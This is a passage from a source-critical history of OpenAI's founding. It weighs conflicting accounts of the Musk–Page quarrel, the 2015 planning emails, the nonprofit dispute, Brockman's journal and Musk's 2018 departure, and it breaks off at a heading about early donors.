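Tegmark told this story to introduce a school of thought that he calls digital utopianism. He didn't connect the argument with OpenAI.

In *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from his biography of Musk, Isaacson (2023) places the argument at Musk's 2013 birthday party, also in Napa Valley. In his version, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, and Musk answered the insult by saying he was pro-human. Isaacson does not claim to have been there and probably heard the story from Musk.

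Three months later, the *New York Times* article *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) placed the argument at a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday in July 2015. The reporters interviewed more than 80 people, including two of the party's guests. But *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), which opened Musk's first lawsuit, put the argument back in 2013.

Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a 2025 summary of a *Wall Street Journal* essay, gives the latest date, describing *Life 3.0* as recalling a "2017 conversation". The book came out in 2017, and somebody evidently mistook its publication year for the year of the conversation.

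| Account | When published or given | How the teller knew | Date of the quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | 2017 | Heard it | 18 July 2015 |
| Isaacson | September 2023 | Probably from Musk | Musk's birthday party, 2013 |
| Metz and colleagues | December 2023 | Interviews, including two guests | Musk's birthday party, July 2015 |
| Musk's complaint | February 2024 | Took part, but lawyers wrote the text | 2013 |
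| Slashdot | 2025 | From an essay about Tegmark's book | 2017 |
| Musk's testimony | April 2026 | Took part | 2015, according to Roytburg |

None of these accounts quotes Page's own recollection of the argument, though he may have described it publicly elsewhere. His side therefore comes from Musk, Tegmark (who admired him but disagreed with him), and whoever spoke to the *Times*.

### Which accounts are independent?

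Two accounts give the date as 2013, but they probably aren't independent. Isaacson paraphrased Musk's warning, and Musk's lawyers put Isaacson's words in quotation marks, as if Musk had said exactly that in 2013. They also wrote "artificial intelligence-systems", with a misplaced hyphen that appears in the online version of Isaacson's extract. They seem to have copied both the passage and the date from there. Musk presumably had a chance to correct the date before his lawyers filed the complaint, but he may not have checked it closely.

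The complaint has other problems with dates. Musk's lawyers wrote that he and Altman began drafting an open letter to the US government in March 2015, and that it came out on 28 October with more than 11,000 signatures, including those of Stephen Hawking and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. This sounds like the letter from the Puerto Rico conference, which had been public since January. The lawyers may have mistaken the date of a page on the Future of Life Institute's new website for the date of the letter.

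The accounts that give July 2015 may also overlap. Metz and colleagues wrote "specieist", the same unusual spelling as Tegmark, and attributed to Page a vision of a "digital utopia", which is close to Tegmark's name for Page's philosophy. The reporters had probably read *Life 3.0*, and Tegmark may have been one of the two guests they interviewed. But their article has details not in his account. They wrote that the two men sat near a fire pit, that Page whispered because of a problem with his vocal cords, and that the argument took place on the first night. Tegmark's date was a Saturday, so if the party ran from Friday to Sunday, one of the accounts has the wrong night.

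### Was it 2013 or 2015?

The year 2015 has much better support. Tegmark was a guest, wrote about the party only two years later, and gave an exact date, which he probably looked up.

Isaacson also seems to have got the order of other events wrong. When Google bought DeepMind, it agreed to set up a board to oversee the ethics of its AI. Isaacson describes the board's only meeting, at SpaceX, before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015, and suggests that Musk started his own dinners on AI safety because the meeting had disappointed him. But Metz and colleagues date the board's first meeting to 14 August 2015. Musk says in his complaint that Hassabis announced the meeting that April, which supports the later date.

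Page was still friendly to Musk after 2013. In 2014, according to Fortune (2023), he told the interviewer Charlie Rose that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity. He also came to Musk's party the following summer. The two may still have quarreled in 2013, but that can't have ended the friendship.

The date matters because Google agreed to buy DeepMind in January 2014. If Page called Musk a specist in 2013, the remark could help explain why Musk tried to stop the sale. Isaacson and the complaint both describe an hour-long call in which Musk and Luke Nosek, a co-founder of PayPal, tried to talk Hassabis out of selling. Musk told Hassabis that "Larry" should not control the future of AI. If Page made the remark in July 2015, well over a year after the sale, Musk must have had other reasons for opposing the deal.

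### The emails of May and June 2015

The released emails show that planning for OpenAI began before the July party. On 25 May, Altman asked Musk whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". He thought many of the top 50 or so researchers would join. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation".

On 24 June, Altman sent Musk a plan for seven to ten people to start work in a spare Y Combinator building in Mountain View. Altman and Musk would govern the project with Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered "Agree on all" that night.

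The dates and wording of the exchange are well supported. Its text is essentially the same in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and in the court exhibit reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*, except that the first gives the time of the reply as 11:05 PM and the second as 11:06 PM. Musk is unlikely to dispute the exchange, since his own lawyers attached it to his complaint.

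Altman therefore made his first proposal 54 days before the party Tegmark described, and Musk approved the plan 24 days before it. Musk's birthday is 28 June, so even a party on that day would have come after both emails. On the scale used in the discussion of OpenAI's name, the claim that the July 2015 quarrel prompted the first proposal is graded "contradicted".

A quarrel in 2013 would have come early enough to lead to OpenAI, but it wouldn't explain why Altman wrote to Musk. Altman made the proposal, and neither of his emails mentions Page. Such a quarrel could explain only why Musk was so receptive.

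The party could still have strengthened Musk's commitment. In June, Altman was asking whether Musk would do anything beyond helping to govern the laboratory, and said public support alone would be useful. Musk did not tell Brockman he would commit funding until November. Someone who had agreed to a plan by email in June might have become much more determined after a friend dismissed his fears in front of their guests.

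### When did the friendship end?

Musk has called Page's insult "the last straw", but accounts differ on when the two men stopped speaking. Metz and colleagues wrote that it was soon after the party, but their article also says both men attended the ethics board's meeting about four weeks later. In court, Musk said that Page refused to speak to him again after he recruited Ilya Sutskever from Google. *Fortune* also attributes the break to the hiring.

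Sutskever committed to OpenAI on 11 December 2015, almost five months after the party. If Page kept speaking to Musk until then, Musk may be combining two grievances, one about Page's views on AI and another about losing a friend.

Musk's role in recruiting Sutskever is also in dispute. In his complaint, Musk credits a phone call he made the day Sutskever agreed, while Brockman gave the court a different account, according to Local News Matters. Musk emailed Altman that day to ask whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and offered to call anyone who seemed uncertain. At 12:15 Altman replied that Sutskever had just given his word. Musk could have called Sutskever shortly before, but the emails don't show whether he did.

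### How Musk could have come to tell it this way

The simplest explanation for the conflicting dates is that there was one memorable quarrel, in July 2015, and that Musk or Isaacson put it two years too early. Both versions include a birthday party in Napa Valley, an argument about machines replacing people, and nearly the same insult. The earlier date also makes a neater story, because it gives Musk a reason to fight the sale of DeepMind.

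Musk may also have merged several arguments into one. Isaacson writes that Musk brought up the dangers of AI "almost obsessively" when he stayed at Page's house, and that Page was dismissive. Page could have used the word more than once, in 2013 as well as 2015. John Dean made a similar error when he combined Nixon's repeated talk of a million dollars into one scene. Musk would then be right that Page's attitude drove him to act, and wrong only in tying it to a particular conversation.

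Musk may instead have turned against Page for a different reason, most likely the sale of DeepMind, and later remembered the insult as the cause because it was more vivid. This would be hard to distinguish from merged memories without private messages from the time.

The most likely account combines two of these explanations. Musk and Page had probably disagreed about AI for years, and the quarrel people remember took place in July 2015. Musk need not have invented anything. He told the story before he sued, and Tegmark had published the insult years earlier.

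The story seems to have become simpler, though. In Isaacson's version, the quarrel was followed by the failed attempt to stop the DeepMind sale, the disappointing ethics board, the dinners on safety, the meeting with Obama and finally the approach to Altman. In court, Musk went straight from the insult to OpenAI. Page's reported position also became harsher. Tegmark remembered him as confident that digital life would turn out well, while Musk testified that Page was content for humans to die out. Page may have said both during a long night, and Tegmark may have softened what he heard. But Musk's version better supports the case for needing the opposite of Google.

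### The dinner at the Rosewood

Some accounts trace OpenAI to a dinner in the summer of 2015 instead. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk dined with Altman and several researchers a few weeks after the party, and he and Altman met at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley. The exact date is unknown.

Brockman described the dinner in a blog post from OpenAI's early years. He placed it in August 2015 and wrote that he, Musk, Altman, Sutskever and "a handful of others" attended. OpenAI was then "just an idea", he wrote, and everyone had come with ideas of their own, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of building safe AI for the benefit of humanity. The emails support this, since they show that the two had agreed on a plan in June.

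Brockman described the dinner again in court in 2026. As Lopatto (2026) summarised it, the group met in Menlo Park to talk about artificial general intelligence, Musk arrived an hour late, and Brockman got a ride home with Altman. The Rosewood is in Menlo Park, so the two accounts are consistent. But Musk was a donor and colleague when Brockman praised his vision, and was suing Brockman by the time he mentioned the late arrival. Both details may be true. The lawyer's questions and Lopatto's choice of what to report could also explain much of the difference.

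Isaacson places the dinner in neighbouring Palo Alto instead and writes that Musk and Altman decided there to found a laboratory, "which they named OpenAI". They can't have chosen the name that evening, because the founders were still looking for one in late November. Isaacson may have meant only that they chose it later, but a reader could easily conclude that the whole organisation took shape over one meal.

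In an even earlier interview, around the time of the launch, Brockman said that OpenAI had started to go from theory to reality "this past January", according to Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company*. This is hard to reconcile with his description of OpenAI as just an idea in August. The wording about January is the reporter's, so Brockman may have been talking about early conversations, or the reporter may have misunderstood him.

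### Other reasons for starting OpenAI

Musk's earliest explanation in the released emails dates from April 2016. The *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd had asked for his reaction after Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical". He wrote to his aide Sam Teller that AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person", and added, "That is why we created OpenAI". He was writing a reply for the press, so he had reason to give a public-spirited answer and leave out a private quarrel.

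Musk had been blunter with Brockman and Altman that February, telling them that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. He didn't mention Page, but Google owned DeepMind, so he could have been worried about both. These messages show that he feared Google's lead in AI, but not that Page's remark caused that fear.

Musk had other reasons to worry about AI before the party. He and Hassabis both say that Hassabis warned him in 2012 that intelligent machines could threaten humanity even on Mars. Musk had also failed to stop Google from buying DeepMind, promised $10 million for safety research and started work with Altman on the letter to the government.

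Page's insult can't explain why the other founders wanted to start a laboratory, because they had their own reasons. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Brockman testified that when he was leaving Stripe, he told Altman he was thinking of "doing an AI thing", and Altman said he was too.

Musk's claim is literally true only if OpenAI would have failed without him and he would have stayed away had Page never insulted him. The first condition is plausible, because Altman wanted Musk's help with recruiting and Musk became a major donor. The second is much harder to believe, because Musk had already agreed to the plan in June.

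### What would settle the date and the cause

The date of the party should be easy to establish. An invitation, the resort's booking records or a guest's photographs with their original timestamps would probably be enough. Tegmark mentions that Page ordered a children's book, *The Day My Butt Went Psycho*, on the spot after Tegmark recommended it, so a receipt may still exist. To test Isaacson's version, a historian would also need to know whether Musk held a birthday party in Napa Valley in 2013 and whether Page was there.

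These records would show when the party took place, but not when Page made the remark. A message a guest sent the next morning mentioning the argument would be better evidence, especially if it quoted the insult. A similar message from 2013 would show that Page had said it before.

Evidence about the cause would have to come from Musk's messages. If he wrote to Altman between the party and the August dinner that the argument with Page had convinced him to go ahead, his story would be largely right, even though Altman proposed the laboratory first. Page could also say what he remembers, though he would be recalling a night more than ten years ago.

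## Did OpenAI's founders agree that it would stay a nonprofit?

Musk's story about Page explains why he wanted an alternative to Google, and his lawsuit was about what kind of organisation it was supposed to be. Everyone agrees that OpenAI began as a nonprofit and that its founders spent the late summer of 2017 discussing a for-profit company. The dispute is over whether the other founders promised Musk that they would keep OpenAI a charity.

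The emails support parts of both stories. In 2015 the founders meant to start a charity, and by July 2017 Musk was ready to move beyond that structure. When the talks failed that September, the others told him they were happy to remain a nonprofit. By November Brockman was writing in his journal that he wanted a for-profit. None of the main published emails contains a promise that OpenAI would never have a for-profit.

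### The two sworn accounts

Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "chose not to" (Quartz, 2026). He said he had been open to a small for-profit subsidiary, as long as it didn't dominate the nonprofit. According to The Ringer, he said he was at first fully confident in the others, then suspected from about 2017 to 2022 that they might be stealing a charity, and then became certain that they had.

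Brockman testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*, 2026). Altman said that the co-founders thought no single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that Musk wanted control of the for-profit (OPB, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*, 2026). Altman also said that Musk wanted this control to pass to his children after his death (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026).

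These accounts are closer than the lawyers made them sound. Both sides accept that a for-profit arm could have been legitimate, and ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reports that Musk and Altman both said they wanted to keep any one person from controlling AGI. The two sides differ over how big the for-profit could become and who would run it.

The phrase "stay a nonprofit" is also ambiguous, since it can mean having no for-profit business at all or keeping a charity in control of a company. The second arrangement is common. Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 of the 100 largest American charities had for-profit subsidiaries, according to Piedmont Exedra. Two founders could therefore both sincerely remember agreeing to a nonprofit but have meant different things by it.

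Retellings also tend to merge what the founders intended in 2015, what they told each other later, and what they promised. Someone can have a plan, or say they like it, without promising to keep to it, so changing the plan later doesn't necessarily break a promise.

### Choosing a legal form in 2015

Altman suggested a nonprofit in his first message to Musk about the laboratory, on 25 May 2015. He wrote that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works" (*OpenAI email archives*). Musk's "I chose not to" therefore gives him sole credit for something Altman had proposed. But Musk did have a say, because Altman needed his money. In October he told Altman that governance was critical and that he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, according to The Verge's *All the evidence revealed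 so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026).

On 20 November Musk suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it. In another email that month, he proposed an "independent, pure play 501c3" (501c3 is the American tax term for a charity). He wrote that it might earn more than it spent, but the surplus would go into its reserves. The Verge dates the charity email only to November, but it was probably the later of the two, because Musk began it by mentioning a great call with Brockman, and Brockman's message of 22 November also refers to a call that day. If so, Musk considered a company and settled on a charity within days.

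This email is the best evidence for his account of what the founders intended. OpenAI left it out of its December 2024 timeline, which quotes only his doubts about the nonprofit. The email doesn't show how long he expected the arrangement to last or what he thought should happen if donations ran short.

The founders filed OpenAI's articles of incorporation on 8 December. The articles say the corporation exists exclusively for charitable purposes and is not organised for anyone's private gain. The Verge also quotes a purpose clause about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", but that clause may come from a later version. Its wording closely matches the charter OpenAI published in April 2018, while the founders' drafts from December 2015 use the term "digital intelligence". The articles establish OpenAI's legal form but don't show that anyone had ruled out a subsidiary.

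Musk helped to write the launch announcement. In his draft of 8 December, he described a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns" and told recruits that "the goal and the structure are right". The version OpenAI published three days later kept most of this. Anyone who joined or donated because of the announcement had good reason to think they were supporting a charity. But the announcement describes OpenAI as it was then and doesn't say what it might become. It is also weak evidence of a promise to Musk, since he was one of the people making the statement.

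Two private messages from 2016 suggest that the founders did not consider the question settled. In May, Brockman told Musk that it was fine to make money from AI and that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". In his reply, Musk asked only who at Google had called. In December, Musk told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move", because people at OpenAI felt less urgency than people at DeepMind.

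The Neuralink email is especially useful because Musk wasn't negotiating with its readers. It shows that within about a year he was having second thoughts about making OpenAI a nonprofit, which fits his claim that he originally meant it to be one.

### The talks of 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders believed they would need far more computing power than donations could buy. On 13 July Brockman met Musk and then texted Shivon Zilis, who was acting as a go-between for Musk. He wrote that Musk had said a nonprofit was definitely the right choice early on but "may not be the right one now". This account is second-hand, but Brockman wrote it the same day to someone who could easily check it with Musk.

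A week later Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman answered that OpenAI should be a nonprofit until the end of 2017 and a for-profit from 2018. Musk didn't object and said he had a tentative plan of his own. On 11 August, after an OpenAI program beat top players at the video game Dota 2, he told the others it was time for the next step.

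Each side has since quoted these talks selectively. In a court filing, Musk's lawyers wrote that he had insisted OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The call notes in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) show that Musk was asking how to "transition from non-profit to something" of that kind. He suggested a B-corp or a C-corp. The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, which can pay its investors but also has a stated public purpose. A C-corp is an ordinary company.

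OpenAI then overstates its case by saying Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a nonprofit controls the company. According to the notes, Musk said only that the nonprofit should "still exist in some form". He didn't say it should own or control the new company. The notes also make his 2026 remark about the tail and the dog hard to reconcile with his 2017 plans, in which the new company looks very much like the main organization.

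In September Musk texted Zilis and others that they should get going on the OpenAI B-corp, "as I promised Greg and Ilya". This is the clearest promise about legal form in the published messages, and it was to create a for-profit. OpenAI says that Musk's financial manager, Jared Birchall, registered the company on 15 September on Musk's instructions. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Musk in court whether he had ever told Zilis to file papers converting OpenAI to a for-profit, Musk said he didn't recall, according to The Next Web's *Musk calls himself 'a fool' on the stand*. The text doesn't flatly contradict him, because the question was about Zilis and a conversion, while the document shows a new company. It would also be unremarkable for him to forget an instruction to an assistant after nearly nine years.

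#### Who would control the company

The documents support Altman's claim that the talks failed over control. A proposed table of shareholdings gave Musk 51.20% and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever 11.01% each. Birchall told Musk it was the version Sutskever and Brockman were proposing. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of 12 to 16 people.

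When OpenAI summarised that email in 2024, it ended the quotation before the word "but", though it printed the full email underneath, as it had with Musk's doubts about the nonprofit. A reader of the summary alone would think Musk had demanded lasting control, when he had written the opposite. Zilis had told Birchall in August that Musk wanted control "to prevent this from going squirrely", so someone close to him was describing it as a safeguard well before the lawsuit.

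Brockman and Sutskever didn't believe the control would be temporary. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time. They recalled him insisting that he had to be chief executive so everyone would know he was in charge, although he had also said he hated the job.

Altman testified that the co-founders objected to any one person controlling AGI. The email broadly supports this, but it shows that Brockman and Sutskever came to the objection late. They admitted that they had been "ready to sweep the long-term AGI control questions under the rug", partly because they were thinking about their shares, while Altman "stood his ground". They also questioned why Altman wanted so much to be chief executive, and noted that his stated reasons had changed.

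The evidence for the story about Musk's children is weaker. Altman told it under oath and OpenAI had published it in January 2026, but both accounts come from the same side, and it doesn't appear in the main published emails from the negotiation.

Sources also disagree about who wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the company. OpenAI attributes the message to Zilis, while the *OpenAI email archives* attribute it to Brockman. The difference matters because Zilis was Musk's adviser and Brockman was bargaining with him. Brockman is more likely to have written it, since Zilis had opened the exchange by asking him to explain the proposal.

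### "A fool" in 2017 and 2026

Musk answered the long email of 20 September nine minutes after it arrived. He told Brockman and Sutskever to either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise, he wrote, he was being "a fool who is essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup".

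This email is strong evidence that, more than six years before he sued, Musk objected to paying for other people's company. It is weak evidence of what the founders had agreed in 2015, because he wrote it five days after a for-profit that he expected to control was registered. He also asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to staying, but didn't say how long OpenAI had to remain a nonprofit. His funding was already paused when he wrote the email, because in late August he had told Birchall to keep holding back his quarterly donation.

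Altman replied the next morning, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Musk had just told the others to either leave or continue as a nonprofit, so he could reasonably have read this as agreement to continue. Read literally, though, the reply only describes how Altman felt that morning. OpenAI gives the same time, 2:17 PM on 20 September, for Musk's email, a follow-up from him and Altman's reply, which is probably a copying error, as the *OpenAI email archives* have three different times.

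On 22 September, Zilis also told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee that they "won't go off doing something else". She said Altman was "great with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it" and had told her that almost everyone at OpenAI now knew the for-profit wasn't happening. Zilis was summarizing the men's views rather than quoting them, but she wrote the summaries the same day, and they are the best evidence that the others reassured Musk.

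In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers described such statements as "assurances" and wrote that Altman had again committed to the nonprofit in a conversation with Zilis, as had Brockman. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Are diary entries of Greg Brockman for OpenAI Elon Musk's best evidence* (2026) quotes the passage. The judge did not find that the men had made a promise, because she was only deciding whether the case should go to trial, and at that stage a judge has to read disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial.

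The Next Web reported that Musk, testifying in 2026, called himself "a fool who created free funding" so that the others could build a startup. This repeats his 2017 email almost phrase for phrase. People seldom remember their exact wording for that long, but Musk had most likely reread the email, perhaps many times. It had been public since 2024, and The Ringer reported that lawyers had already shown it during the trial.

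Musk's testimony and his 2017 email should count as one piece of evidence, because he may have reread the email before he testified. Rereading it would not be dishonest, and the feeling may be as real as it was in 2017. An interview from around 2020 in which he used the same words would be much better evidence that he had remembered them unaided. He had also changed the meaning a little, from a warning in 2017 that he would be a fool if he kept paying without a commitment to a claim in 2026 that he had been a fool.

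### Brockman's journal

Brockman's journal from the autumn of 2017 became the most quoted document in the case, but people have often misquoted it. Two of these misquotations make him look worse. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI cofounder's notes seemingly point to plan with Altman to oust Musk* quotes him as writing that it was "super clear" how to get to a for-profit. In the longer extract that OpenAI published, he wrote that it was "not super clear", which makes more sense after the word "but". The Next Web quotes him as writing "I cannot believe that we committed to non-profit", but he wrote that they could not *say* they were committed.

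OpenAI is a party to the case, and it chose which passages to print and where to cut them. But where Musk's lawyers quoted the same passages, the wording matches except for changes the lawyers marked, so the printed text is probably accurate.

#### The entry of 6 November 2017

OpenAI says that by early November, Musk was pressing for a merger with Tesla. He had also asked Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for some time. According to OpenAI, they considered this but never accepted.

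After breakfast with Sutskever on 6 November, Brockman wrote that "we truly want the b-corp". Later in the entry he worried about what to tell Musk. He wrote that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", and then that he didn't want to say so, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Next he drafted something they could say instead, that they had concerns and wanted to see how fundraising went. A few lines below, he added that "the true answer is that we want him out".

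He then recorded a talk with Zilis about how a nonprofit could ever raise billions. He couldn't see turning OpenAI into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". He predicted that Musk would accuse them of dishonesty, because they still wanted a for-profit but without Musk, and he wrote that Musk would be telling the story "correctly".

The next passage describes a meeting with Musk, who thought they would fail to raise the money but encouraged them to try. Brockman was pleased with how the meeting had gone. He ended with another realization, that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", by which he meant "to convert to a b-corp without him". He called that "pretty morally bankrupt".

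#### How far the entry helps each side

The line about a lie helps Brockman more than the headlines suggested, because he was trying to avoid giving an assurance that might turn out to be false. When Gonzalez Rogers paraphrased the line in January, she left out the condition about three months, so in her version the assurance would have been a lie regardless. The entry also fits Brockman's testimony that he hadn't made a commitment, because he would hardly have debated whether to make one if he thought he already had.

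The rest of the entry helps Musk. Brockman expected Musk to accuse them one day of hiding their wish for a for-profit, and he thought Musk would be right. OpenAI now says that this preference "was not a secret" and that Musk and his staff knew about it. Musk and his staff certainly knew that Brockman and Sutskever had wanted a for-profit in September. But Zilis had since told Musk that the two wanted to continue as a nonprofit, and Brockman's words suggest he hadn't fully corrected that impression.

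In court, Brockman said that the line about stealing referred to voting Musk off the board, according to *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. He thought removing Musk would have served the mission, but that "it would be hard to look at yourself in the mirror". The context partly supports him, because he and Sutskever were considering whether to remove Musk, and elsewhere in the entry he recorded Sutskever's feeling that it would be immoral. But Brockman described converting OpenAI without Musk as morally bankrupt. Removing Musk would have been a step towards that, so Brockman's explanation is probably honest about what was on his mind but too narrow to account for the whole sentence.

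The line doesn't prove there was a promise. People can think it wrong to push out a partner who paid for most of a project even if they never promised him anything. Events also didn't go the way Brockman feared. Musk chose to leave, and OpenAI announced the for-profit arm more than a year later.

In an earlier entry, from August 2017, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to 1B?" He agreed in his deposition that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and said that it "definitely mattered", according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). Local News Matters reported that he told the jury at trial that a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. The two answers are consistent with each other, with the journal, and with his and Sutskever's admission to Musk that September that they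 had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions.

### Why Musk left

On 31 January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The remedies he saw were a major expansion of OpenAI, of Tesla's AI work, or perhaps of both at once. He also complained about the weak board and how things had been managed. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work at Tesla, then wrote to him that attaching OpenAI to Tesla was the most promising option. Early the next morning, Musk forwarded that message and said Tesla was the only path with any hope of matching Google.

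In November 2018, Musk explained his departure to Gabe Newell, a co-founder of the games company Valve. He said he had "lost confidence that OpenAI could muster the resources" to be a counterweight to Google, and that he would attempt this through Tesla. He was writing privately to someone outside the dispute, and he doesn't mention a broken promise in the passages The Verge quotes. This is hard to reconcile with the second phase he described in court, when he already suspected the others of stealing a charity. He may have kept that suspicion from Newell, but in the 2018 messages released so far, he gives a different reason for leaving.

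Musk also told the jury that he had "lost confidence in the team". He used nearly the same phrase with Newell in 2018, but his main complaint then was about resources.

OpenAI's retellings also contain errors. In its December 2024 timeline, OpenAI says that in January 2018 Musk predicted certain failure "unless we merged into Tesla", which combines his email of 31 January with one he sent the next day. In an earlier version from March 2024, quoted by Entrepreneur, he left after "saying that our probability of success was 0". He sent the email giving OpenAI a 0% chance on 26 December 2018, ten months after he left. He may also have said it aloud in February, but OpenAI seems to have misdated a memorable insult, moving it back to the moment when it best explained his exit.

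Even the date he left is less clear than it seems. On 25 March Zilis told him that he was "still technically on the board" and should send Altman a resignation effective 20 February. If he took her advice, he sent the resignation more than a month after its effective date.

#### What the others told him in 2018

On 31 January, Brockman sent Musk a list of ways for OpenAI to keep the moral high ground, starting with "try our best to remain a non-profit". He wrote this 86 days after the journal entry, so it is some of the better evidence for Musk's side. But "try our best" is a hedge, and in the same email Brockman mentioned a "very large appetite for investments" and a new fundraising structure that Altman was working on.

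Less than eight weeks later, Zilis told Musk that the structure would let companies invest for a return of up to 50 times their money. Altman sent him the terms in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. The only change Musk is known to have requested was a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the for-profit. OpenAI is therefore right that it didn't create the for-profit behind his back. His failure to object is weaker evidence that he approved, since he had left the board and may have thought it was no longer his place to.

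### The staff meeting of February 2018

Musk said goodbye to OpenAI's staff at a meeting on 20 February 2018. Joshua Achiam, a researcher who is now OpenAI's "chief futurist", estimated that 50 or 60 people attended. Most other disputed conversations in this history had two to four participants.

Achiam testified that Musk gave two reasons for leaving OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra. Musk had a conflict of interest because Tesla was going to expand its AI work and recruit the same engineers. He was also unhappy with OpenAI's progress against DeepMind and wanted to move faster on his own. Several people from the safety staff asked about the danger of starting a race. When Achiam told him that racing to build AGI was unsafe, Musk became defensive and called him a jackass. At the next staff meeting, Achiam's colleagues gave him a small trophy with a golden jackass, inscribed "Never stop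 being a jackass for safety."

The Ringer reported that Musk told the jury he doesn't yell at people and that if he had used the word, it was surely as a joke. Achiam said that Musk "snapped", according to Lopatto and Field (2026). Musk's and Achiam's accounts differ mainly on tone, which witnesses can easily judge differently and a written record might not have captured.

Brockman remembered a harsher speech. According to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*, he testified that Musk planned to develop AI at Tesla without regard for safety. He quoted Musk as saying there was no purpose in the sheep "dictating safety" if the wolves were not. Achiam said more cautiously that it "sounded like" Musk wanted to race. In OpenAI's friendlier 2024 version, Musk encouraged the staff to pursue their own path to raising billions. Musk could have said all of this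 in one meeting, and Brockman, Achiam and OpenAI may each have repeated the part that suited the occasion.

Messages from the same month support Achiam's account of the reasons. Musk texted Zilis that he would "actively try to move three or four people" from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he focused on Tesla. Neither of them was writing for OpenAI's staff, so the messages are independent of what people remember from the meeting.

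The insult is also well supported. *The New York Times* reported it in 2023, before Musk sued, and the trophy suggests that people were already retelling it within weeks. A photograph of the trophy or an engraver's receipt would establish when it was made. But the trophy also made the exchange a well-known story at the company, so employees who tell it now may be remembering the joke more than the meeting. Achiam and Brockman also both have large financial stakes in OpenAI. A former employee who left for Tesla that spring would be a better witness than several more who stayed.

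The Verge's list of the exhibits released by 1 May 2026 includes no notes from the meeting. With so many people in the room, somebody probably sent a message about it that afternoon. Such a message might also help check Altman's testimony that Musk's departure raised morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach. Zilis wrote that month that Sutskever was "visibly devastated" after Musk told the founders he was leaving. Both accounts could be true, since Altman was speaking only of those employees.

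### What the founders intended, said and promised

On the scale used for the naming of OpenAI, the main claims in the dispute come out as follows:

| Claim | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| In 2015 the founders intended OpenAI to be a nonprofit. | Documented | Altman's first proposal, Musk's "pure play" email and the articles |
| In 2015 they intended any for-profit arm to stay small. | Unconfirmed | Musk's testimony; none of the main emails from 2015 discusses it |
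| In 2017 Musk supported creating a for-profit. | Documented | His text about the B-corp and the notes of the September call |
| After the talks failed, the others said they wanted to keep the nonprofit. | Documented | Altman's reply and Zilis's reports |
| Brockman hid from Musk that he still wanted a for-profit. | Contested | His journal points one way and OpenAI's later account the other |
| The others promised Musk that OpenAI would always be a nonprofit. | Unconfirmed | Musk's account against Brockman's denial, with no document that settles it |

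Musk needed the last claim most. His lawyers had access to the other side's emails and a private journal, so a clear written promise would probably have come out, but a spoken one could have left no record. The founders often talked by phone, and after an argument like the one in September, somebody may well have assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. He could have taken that as a promise when the speaker meant only that the for-profit was off for now, and both could have remembered their own interpretation ever since.

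## How much did early donors give OpenAI, and what did they say it was for?

Accounts of how much the early donors gave OpenAI conflict, even though payments leave records, unlike a spoken promise about its legal form, which may have left none. Musk has put his own total at anything from $38 million to about $100 million, and people disagree about who pledged the $1 billion that OpenAI announced at its launch. The donors' reasons are harder to check than the sums, but Open Philanthropy published its reasons in 2017, so historians can at least compare later explanations of its grant with what it wrote then.

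### Who pledged the $1 billion?

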